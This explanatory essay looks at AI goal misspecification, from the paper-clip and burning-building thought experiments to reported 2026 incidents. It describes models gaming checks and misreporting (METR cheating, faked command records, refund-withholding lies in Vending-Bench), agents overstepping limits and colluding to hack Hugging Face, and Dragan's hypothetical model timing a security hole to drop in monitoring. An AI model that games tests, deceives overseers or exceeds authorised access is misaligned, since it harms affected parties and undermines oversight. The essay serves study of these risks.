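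Loosemore also asks how such a machine could have become dangerous. A machine that ignored contradictions this glaring would presumably have ignored them throughout its development, and would have been too stupid to reach superintelligence. In a version of the argument titled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicts that the machine would notice the incoherence in its own design and change itself to become more stable and probably safer. Sotala had trouble seeing the point at first but came to think it was important.

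It is a good argument against one kind of machine. If the nanny's goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, and it treats dopamine as a sign of happiness, then the drip is a factual mistake that a clever nanny should catch. But suppose its goal is simply to maximise the amount of dopamine in people's brains. The drip then conflicts with what its makers meant but not with its goal, so the nanny has no mistake to correct. It also need not have blundered on the way to superintelligence. While it could raise dopamine only by cooking well and treating illnesses, it would have looked like an excellent nanny.

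### GPT-4 and the value of an outcome

When Loosemore wrote, no machine understood everyday requests well enough to test any of this. By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 understood them well, and some people concluded that the worry illustrated by the burning building had been unfounded.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued more narrowly that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had expected two things to be hard. The first was specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is, roughly as an ordinary person would, and the second was getting an AI to care about that function. He thought GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had believed. He didn't claim that they had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

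GPT-4 tells people openly which outcomes are good and which are bad, and Barnett judged it to be nearly as reliable as an average person, at least in text. His claim goes beyond understanding, since a machine could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use its answer as an objective function. He also pointed out that GPT-4 usually carries out instructions as people intend them, which takes more than being able to explain them.

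Barnett had evidence that MIRI once considered this difficult. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the sorcerer's apprentice story in the film *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail in any such way.

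Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good at language so early, before it could match people at general science. In 2010 somebody had remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he had replied, "Well said." If that were true, a machine that understood the man's wish would already be nearly powerful enough to take over the world, and it would be too late to use its understanding to make it safe. But GPT-4 understood English sentences and had nothing like that power.

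#### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had left out a step. The complexity of wishes was meant to show how much has to go into the AI's own preferences, and never that an AI would have trouble predicting what people want. In his view, nobody knows a reliable way to put anything into those preferences, and doing so is harder and more dangerous when the thing is intricate than when it is simple.

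In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the example is about the algorithmic complexity of human values and doesn't involve an AI. That complexity matters for the goals an AI needs to have, not for what it can know.

The essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point. The pump can't understand or misunderstand anything, so its failure isn't a failure of understanding. His claim that the essay has nothing to do with AI is harder to accept. In another essay from 2007, he linked to it while describing people who make wishes to the genie of an imagined AI. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 retelling, presents the pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a super-butler, and adds that a mind which didn't evolve with us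 "wouldn't know what not to do". Yudkowsky now rejects that reading, but it can't simply be a confusion that began with GPT-4, because it dates back to at least 2012. One reviewer of Barnett's post called Yudkowsky's denial implausible.

Barnett has conceded that he wrote carelessly. A year later he restated his view without relying on what MIRI had once believed. He says that around 2015, many people thinking about AI safety imagined a general AI that would never deviate from a slightly flawed goal. He considers language models to be general AIs, and says they usually do what their users meant.

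#### Whether a judge can be a goal

The two men also disagreed about how much it would help to have a function that evaluated outcomes correctly. Barnett argued that developers would then only need to make an AI care about the function's output, which is simple, rather than about something as complicated as human values.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. Suppose it is a person who presses a button when she likes an outcome. An AI that experimented to find out what controls the button would discover that it could get the button pressed by drugging her or by building a robot to seize the button. If the judge is a language model, the AI could alter the model or the description of the outcome that the model receives.

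Barnett replied that this was a different difficulty and didn't affect his claim about specifying values. He is right on that narrow point, because a developer who can consult GPT-4 doesn't have to think of the window, the burns, the monster and the dog in advance. But he hasn't shown that training would make an AI pursue the judge's honest verdict rather than something that usually accompanies it.

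His evidence may help with that too, although neither side yet knows how much. A network trained on human writing already contains something like a concept of what people want, so training might only have to select it. Picking one concept out of a billion takes about 30 bits of information, far less than writing a morality from scratch. But those billion concepts include both "what people want" and "what the people scoring me will approve of". If both lead to the same behaviour in every training example, the scores will be the same whichever one the network follows.

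### The house of cards

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024) describes how her worry changed. Dragan, who ran a robotics lab at Berkeley before taking a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, began working on the problem in 2015. At the time, she pictured a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a beautiful house of cards. She was afraid the robot wouldn't know that the person wanted the cards left alone. One of her students worked on how a robot could infer this just from the fact that the house was still standing.

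By October 2024 Dragan could put the question to Gemini, Google's language model, and it would answer that the person probably cared about the house of cards. She no longer expects a capable model to lack this knowledge, but she now worries that developers can't extract it and make it the target of training. Instead they collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and train the first model to score well on those predictions.

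Dragan's main example is a model that writes software. Its developers give it good feedback whenever one of its code changes goes live. The changes are efficient and pass their tests, but some contain subtle faults that human reviewers miss. The model therefore learns to produce changes that go live, which is slightly different from producing changes that do what people want. For a while nobody can see the difference, and the developers come to trust the model. They ask it to help with AI research, which involves running experiments, so they temporarily give it more permissions and stop reading everything it writes. The model's best move is now to slip in a change that opens a security hole, so it can later deploy code without oversight. Dragan says the result might be lots of code changes, "kinda like lots of paper clips".

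Some invented numbers show why the model behaves well until then. Suppose it earns one point for each change that goes live and submits 20 a day. Reviewers accept 12 of them, so honest work earns 360 points in 30 days. With the security hole, all 20 would go live and it would earn 600 in the same time. If anyone catches the model making the hole, the developers withdraw it and it earns nothing.

While reviewers read everything, they would catch the attempt 90 per cent of the time. Trying is then worth 60 points, and the model keeps working honestly. If the chance of being caught drops to 5 per cent once the model has the extra permissions, trying is worth 570 points. The model's goal and its understanding of the developers have stayed the same, but its best action changes when the chance of being caught falls below 40 per cent.

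This model can include the fact that nobody wants a security hole, but the calculation uses that fact only to estimate how likely people are to stop the model.

Dragan adds that such knowledge gives the model a reason to deceive. If it believed that people wanted endless code changes, it wouldn't hide what it was doing, and they would have plenty of chances to correct it. (She assumes that developers have taught it to ask for oversight before it does anything consequential.) A model that knows people would object can succeed on a large scale only by hiding its actions or preventing people from intervening. The objection that a clever system would know what people meant is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a system that knows this and still has the wrong goal is harder to catch than one that is confused.

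The story is hypothetical, and Dragan calls it oversimplified. It requires a model that can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training, and she says that without this ability "we're okay".

#### Asking the model

When Dragan tells this story, people ask why developers don't skip the human ratings and ask the model what people want. She considers this promising, but the answers weren't yet stable enough. She describes asking a model whether, if making people truly happy were very costly, it would do something that only made them think they were happy. It answered no when she asked for yes or no with an explanation, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but yes when she asked for yes or no alone.

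Human ratings also have faults. In another of Dragan's examples, somebody asks a model to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which teaches the model that this is how to book a table. He would have objected if he had known about the hacking, but the training uses only his approval.

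Rating-based training can also pull a model away from a request that it understands. For about a year in the GPT-4 period, one user asked ChatGPT every week for a poem that didn't rhyme. By his account, the poems rhymed anyway, even though ChatGPT could explain rhyme in a separate conversation and could point to the rhyming words when he complained. An older and much weaker model, apparently with little or no such training, wrote an unrhymed poem on its first attempt. This is one person's informal test, but it separates what a model knows from what training has made it do, and a wrong answer does little harm.

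### Asking a model about paper clips

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) put the paper-clip scenario to a language model. They had a model recall moments from 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision, and list other actions the robot or AI could have taken. Three people then judged a small sample of these actions. The main results cover the 189 actions on which all three agreed.

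Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the same actions and agreed with the human judges on 79.4 per cent of them when asked whether each action was desirable. Agreement rose to 95.8 per cent when the model was given the best-performing list of principles, an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and asked whether each action violated them. The second question is easier, so the principles may not account for the whole improvement. The judges approved of only 21.2 per cent of the actions that the machines chose in the original stories.

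In the paper-clip question, an AI built to maximise paper clips is already planning to take over mines and power grids, and regards people as a source of atoms. Of the seven possible next steps, the judges rejected the two that put paper clips above everything else and accepted the other five, including stopping to ask the creators for clarification. Given a list of principles, Gemini agreed with the judges on all seven. The researchers then tried to talk Gemini into the wrong answer. In one version, the AI's owner insists that humanity will die out without unlimited paper clips. Gemini still labelled taking over the world economy as undesirable, even without the principles.

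Sermanet and colleagues call this the Paperclip Paradox. They suggest that a machine that trivially misunderstands its instructions may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful in general. They also think their results may count against the orthogonality thesis.

The results are good evidence for Loosemore's point that a superintelligence would realise nobody wanted the Earth turned into paper clips. But the orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent system *can* have almost any goal, and one model's sensible answers don't contradict that. Gemini also had nothing to gain or lose from its answers. It was labelling actions on a list, not carrying them out, and it had probably met the stories in training.

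In the same study, however, the researchers also told Gemini to swap its understanding of good and bad. When it had no principles to consult, its agreement with the judges fell to 23.3 per cent, while guessing would have scored about 51. To score so far below chance, the model must have identified most of the right answers and given the opposite ones. The short instruction had reversed how it used its knowledge but left the knowledge intact. With the longest list of principles, about 300,000 characters, agreement under the same instruction was 92.3 per cent, so detailed rules can prevent such a reversal.

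To compare what a model says with what it does, researchers would have to ask it what the people who set a task want, then give it the task, the tools and a tempting shortcut. The tests in which language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism come closer to this because they record what the models did.

### Giving the pump a judge

We can apply Barnett's proposal to the pump. Suppose the man connects it to a language model that checks whether each outcome is the rescue he wanted, and the pump resets until the model accepts one. As before, if he does nothing, his mother has a one in ten chance of being rescued and a nine in ten chance of dying. The model accepts every real rescue but also mistakes one death in 10,000 for a rescue.

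The chance of a real rescue is 0.1, and the chance of a death that the judge approves is 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00009, so after the resets about one approved outcome in 1,100 is a death. His one-line wish has raised her chance of survival from 10 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. The 2007 essay didn't allow for this because there was no judge to connect at the time.

Suppose a maximiser replaces the pump and searches a million plans for the one the judge rates highest. If nine in ten of the plans would kill her and the judge misses one death in 10,000, about 90 deadly plans get past it. If the judge rates even one of those above the best real rescue, the maximiser will always pick a deadly plan. Widening the search can outweigh improvements in the judge. With a billion plans and a judge a hundred times as accurate, about 900 deadly plans get through.

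Yudkowsky's warning about short wishes still applies in this second case. A borrowed judge is a far better rule than a hand-written one such as distance from the building, which still fails. But a system that searches hard enough for a high score will find where the judge is wrong, unless its goal also includes what the judge was meant to assess. The man's wish could be one line long only because the judge supplied the rest, so the maximiser inherits the judge's mistakes as well as its common sense.

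## AI systems that met the stated goal and missed the intended one

Trained AI systems have been finding flaws in their scoring rules for at least a decade, first in video games and, by 2026, on another company's servers.

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

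The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in a circle and knocked them over each time they came back, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

The closest thought experiment is the household robot that earns points by switching the coffee maker off and on. Both systems repeatedly collect a reward for a step along the way and never complete the job. But Clark and Amodei weren't careless in using the game's score, which works well enough for people because people who play a racing game already want to finish the race. They suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

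The program steering the boat did not try to get anything outside the game, such as more computing power, or to keep anyone from ending the run. The paper-clip argument depends on a system that would try to do such things.

### Testing for means nobody asked for

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue their goals by means nobody requested, such as copying themselves. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does.

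A positive result in a test like this would support the third premise of the paper-clip argument, instrumental convergence, but not the first, that the system has a final goal with no upper limit. A model that copies itself to get a job done may have no use for the copies once the job is over. The reason for the copying also matters, because language models are trained on many stories about machines that copy themselves, and the same behaviour could come from imitating those stories or from working out that copies would help.

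*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a result closer to Stuart Russell's coffee robot. In experiments the previous year, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The researchers had built those scenarios, so the experiments, like the laboratory examples of misgeneralised goals, are weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work.

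### A shop told to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives language models a small business to run. In its Vending-Bench test, a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model manages stock, prices and daily fees, and has to handle failed deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who don't deal fairly. The second version of the test has one headline score, which is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model is told to maximise that balance.

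In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. According to an Andon Labs summary quoted in Inc., Claude's methods included price collusion, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. In one case, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund but, after further reasoning, kept the money.

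The model's end-of-year review, quoted on the unofficial site Claude World, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies because it had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year". According to the site, the model also got 40 per cent off from one supplier after claiming to order only from them, when it had also been buying from their competitors.

When several models ran vending machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

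Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the company found none of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of that behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5. The model told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist. It also planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations at the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

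Claude Opus 5 later set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also broke an agreement in the same competition, suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

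These models behave much like the barista that throws the coffee. Paying a $3.50 refund lowers the final balance by $3.50, and withholding it costs nothing unless customers buy less afterwards. A real shop's bank balance is a fairly good proxy for honest trading, because an owner who lied this freely would lose customers and might end up in court. This holds in a simulation only to the extent that it includes those consequences.

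The intended goal is less clear. The owner of a real shop would want profit without fraud, so a model that lied to suppliers would defeat the owner's purpose. It is less clear that the lying defeated the purpose of Andon Labs, which wanted to learn what a model does when it runs a business for a long time without supervision, including whether it lies.

Opus 4.8 may have earned less simply because it was weaker in some respects, rather than because of its honesty. It also did worse than its predecessors on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test.

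### Three answers to one measurement

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, forbids certain methods in its tasks. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol used them so often that METR couldn't settle on a result.

METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR wants to know what the model can do, and uses whether its solutions pass as a stand-in.

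METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

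METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what it does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The same set of attempts can produce different time horizons depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is over 20 hours. If METR leaves out the four tasks it cheated on, the model has solved three out of six, or 50 per cent, and the horizon is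 20 hours.

Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative, so the middle interval is very wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

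This resembles Anca Dragan's story of the model that learns to get its code changes accepted, when people wanted good code. In the barista story, the café owner never told her robot not to throw the coffee, whereas some of METR's tasks did disallow what GPT-5.6 Sol went on to do. The specified goal included both what the instructions said and what the checks would accept. These conflicted, and the model often followed the checks, a problem that a longer list of instructions doesn't fix.

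METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed a number of incidents in its own use of the model and told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse ones too. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

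### The attack on Hugging Face

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI began a test of its models' hacking skills that ended with an attack on another company. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software and one known flaw in it. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which serves as proof that it got in. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions clearly told the agent to use only the specified flaw and claimed that it would fail if it used anything else.

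OpenAI ran the test to find out how capable the models were and therefore what safeguards they needed. According to its technical report, it switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents on computers it believed were isolated.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

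#### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the software. They could have submitted it for a perfect score. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They tried to replace the target software with an easier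 version, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the scorer worked.

That search led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other runs of the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

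#### Why they did it

At first the motive seemed to be to copy answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and recorded every reason in each one's chain of thought. The reasons included getting information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, finding solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and a broader interest in obtaining passwords or shared computers for 66. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions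 or records for about 30.

OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going for days after they had the right flag.

The chains of thought also indicate that the agents realised they were breaking the rules. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So the agents knew what people wanted but aimed at something else, and the burning-building debate is about this gap between knowing what people want and pursuing it.

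A few agents refused to join, and the group kept to some limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, though the hacking went on. But of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. A search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a person and that no agent actually alerted anyone.

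The exact figures make these findings look more certain than they are. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they had no time to check in detail how it classified motives. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

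#### Patches and impossible tasks

The cheating became so destructive partly because the published version of ExploitGym checks how an agent obtained its flag, a patch much like the café owner's. Agents that believed the check was in place gave up a trick that would have harmed nobody and turned to falsifying records and breaking into other people's computers.

Adding rules worked in the café because the robot could always carry the coffee properly. When a task is impossible, an agent has no honest way to pass, so each new rule only affects how it cheats or whether it gives up.

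OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up. It is now training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, and rewarding them for correctly recognising such tasks. Suppose passing a task earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and correctly reporting that the task is impossible earns 0.2. An agent that was sure its task was impossible would then cheat only if it thought cheating had more than a 20 per cent chance of earning a pass.

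Reports that a task is impossible are hard to check. If the scorer accepts every report, an agent with a one in ten chance of solving a hard task honestly does better to call it impossible, since that scores 0.2 for certain and trying scores 0.1 on average. Preventing this requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym's developers can't always tell.

#### Which story it resembles

The argument from the earlier thought experiments that fits best is Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a system trained to please a judge may interfere with the judge, or with the description of events the judge receives. The agents attempted both. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, the agents tried to fool the automated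 scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool people, although the same techniques would alter records that people read.

Russell's coffee robot, which guards its off switch, is a poorer fit for the agents in July. Many of them volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, so that the others could learn something about cheating. One agent promised to take part, then hesitated, and another pressed it to keep its word. The hesitant agent weighed its remaining resources against the benefit to the group and wrote, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice".

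This is partly because an agent that already expects to fail its task loses almost nothing by being switched off early. But helping strangers with other tasks doesn't raise its own score, so an agent that maximised only that score would have had no reason to volunteer.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together on shared tasks. If this training also explains the helpfulness, then the helpfulness is a misgeneralised goal, much like that of the agent that kept following its partner after the partner had become a bad guide. In July, one agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

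### How close any of this comes to the paper-clip maximiser

The July incident is good evidence for instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks all sought internet access, passwords, administrator rights and computers. Nobody had asked them to obtain these resources, which would help with almost anything they tried next. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. OpenAI hadn't built the test to provoke this behaviour, unlike the researchers who set up the blackmail scenarios.

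The incident also gives some support to the premises that the agent is capable enough to get its way and that nobody stops it in time. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual network activity to an earlier run of ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop. People did stop these agents, but too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face. Norbert Wiener had feared that people would act too late to stop fast machines from doing harm.

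None of these systems, however, showed evidence of a final goal with no upper limit. The boat's points mattered only within the game, the shop's balance mattered only until the end of the year, and each of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheats was for a single task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which is a goal with an obvious limit.

The agents in July carried on long after they had the right flag, much like the agent that keeps recounting its million paper clips. But they expected the scorer to reject their flags, so by their reckoning they still had nearly everything to gain, while the paper-clip agent has almost nothing left to gain.

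It is harder to say whether their goal was a lasting one. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others, so the project outlived the agent that began it. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board at the start of July, and agents built a new one within days. The models had picked up a tendency in training to look for one another and pool their efforts when they were stuck, and that tendency survived the erasure. This doesn't show that any of them had a plan it would have resumed in a different job.

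#### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can argue that people wrote much of this behaviour into the tests. In Vending-Bench, the model is reportedly prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and when it lies to simulated suppliers it may be bluffing as a poker player would. METR itself believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how much a model cheats. The agents in July were in a hacking test with safeguards off, and many had an impossible task. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

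Part of the cause must lie in the models, though, not only in their instructions. Opus 4.8 ran the same kind of shop as Opus 4.6, but Andon Labs didn't find the same deception. In ExploitGym, the agents used methods that their instructions ruled out.

In the earliest episode in OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May, an agent in training was given a task that also had nothing to do with hacking. It had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break through the restriction and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training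 had reinforced these attempts.

The sceptic's point weakens some stories more than others. If a badly designed test caused the behaviour, then someone specified a goal badly and a capable system pursued it as specified. That is the barista story's only claim, so the sceptic largely agrees with it.

The objection is stronger against the paper-clip maximiser, which has a single fixed goal. A model that becomes 100 times less likely to attack other computers when its instructions and software change seems to have a habit that certain conditions bring out. The drop doesn't rule out a hidden fixed goal, since a machine with one might also behave well under those conditions. But nothing in the July transcripts suggests a hidden goal, and those agents were remarkably frank about what they were doing.

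A more direct test for an unlimited goal would be to let an agent succeed, leave it with its computers and passwords, and see whether it stops. The attack on Hugging Face ended too early to show whether its agents would have stopped on their own. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, probably before they could submit their answers.

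## The objection that the stories are too fanciful

None of the systems in the incidents of 2026 was seen to pursue a single goal without limit, and many critics doubt that any machine ever will. They call the stories fanciful for different reasons. Some say that nobody builds machines like the ones in the stories. Others think the philosophical claims behind the stories are false, or that an absurd example isn't evidence of anything. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

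### Machines with one goal

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. On this view, a machine that gave up everything else for paper clips would not be intelligent. After the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He accepts there that AI is dangerous but thinks predictions of doom may be counterproductive. According to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker thinks the paper-clip scenario confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate, and he is more worried about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

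The objection that these stories assume machines want to dominate, which LeCun and Zador also made, is wrong. Readers pointed this out in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, where one quoted Pinker's joke about a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination". Russell's coffee robot has no desire to dominate and still disables its off switch.

Pinker's point about conflicting goals is better. Suppose a machine divides all available resources between paper clips and people, and gives paper clips 99 per cent of the weight. If every unit given to clips adds 0.99 to the score and every unit given to people adds 0.01, people get nothing. But if the score depends on the logarithm of each amount, so that each further unit adds less, the highest-scoring division gives people 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of a solar system would be plenty to live on. The paper-clip story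 excludes this outcome because its machine has only one goal and values each further clip as much as the last.

But having many goals protects people only if their welfare is one of those goals. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that pursues many things at once can still reduce anything missing from its objective to the lowest possible level.

Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* describes the danger without a maximiser. A sewage pipeline in Washington, DC, ruptured after a long delay in repairs, which was partly due to concern that the work might harm an endangered species of bat. Most people who read this can't believe that anyone let bats get in the way. The essay imagines a very capable AI that regards people as those readers regard bats, and demolishes Phoenix to build a solar farm. Such an AI could have as many goals as a city council and still give people too little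 weight. The anecdote also supports Pinker a little, because officials with many other concerns delayed sewer repairs partly to protect an animal that had no power over them.

#### An older kind of AI

A more technical complaint is that the story describes the AI of an earlier period. Brown relays this argument in *Screaming in a windowless van* from Sam, a writer with experience of both the theory and the practice of AI. Before language models, researchers could teach a machine to "want" things fairly directly. One string of numbers described the state of the world, another described what the program might do in each state, and training strengthened the moves that led to reward. A paper-clip maximiser can be seen as such a system with an underspecified reward. But Sam says the method has settled on a stable strategy only in narrow settings such as simple video games, because a larger world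 requires too much data and time.

This was a strong objection when language models did little except predict text. By 2026, developers were also training them with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which in one run at OpenAI encouraged agents to look for hidden files. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scored well, which is enough to produce the kind of failure in the barista story even if it doesn't give the model one overriding goal.

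#### Accidents without a goal

Researchers at Anthropic have raised a newer version of the complaint. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper they presented at a machine-learning conference in Rio de Janeiro. In it, they ask whether advanced systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by misbehaving in scattered ways that reflect no goal at all, which they call a "hot mess".

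To tell these apart, they use a standard decomposition of error. In its simplest form,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that answers 14 four times has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A system that answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is 10.

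The researchers found that failures became more scattered as tasks got harder. They expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the paper-clip argument is weaker, because a machine that fails at random has no reason to stop people switching it off or to hide what it has done.

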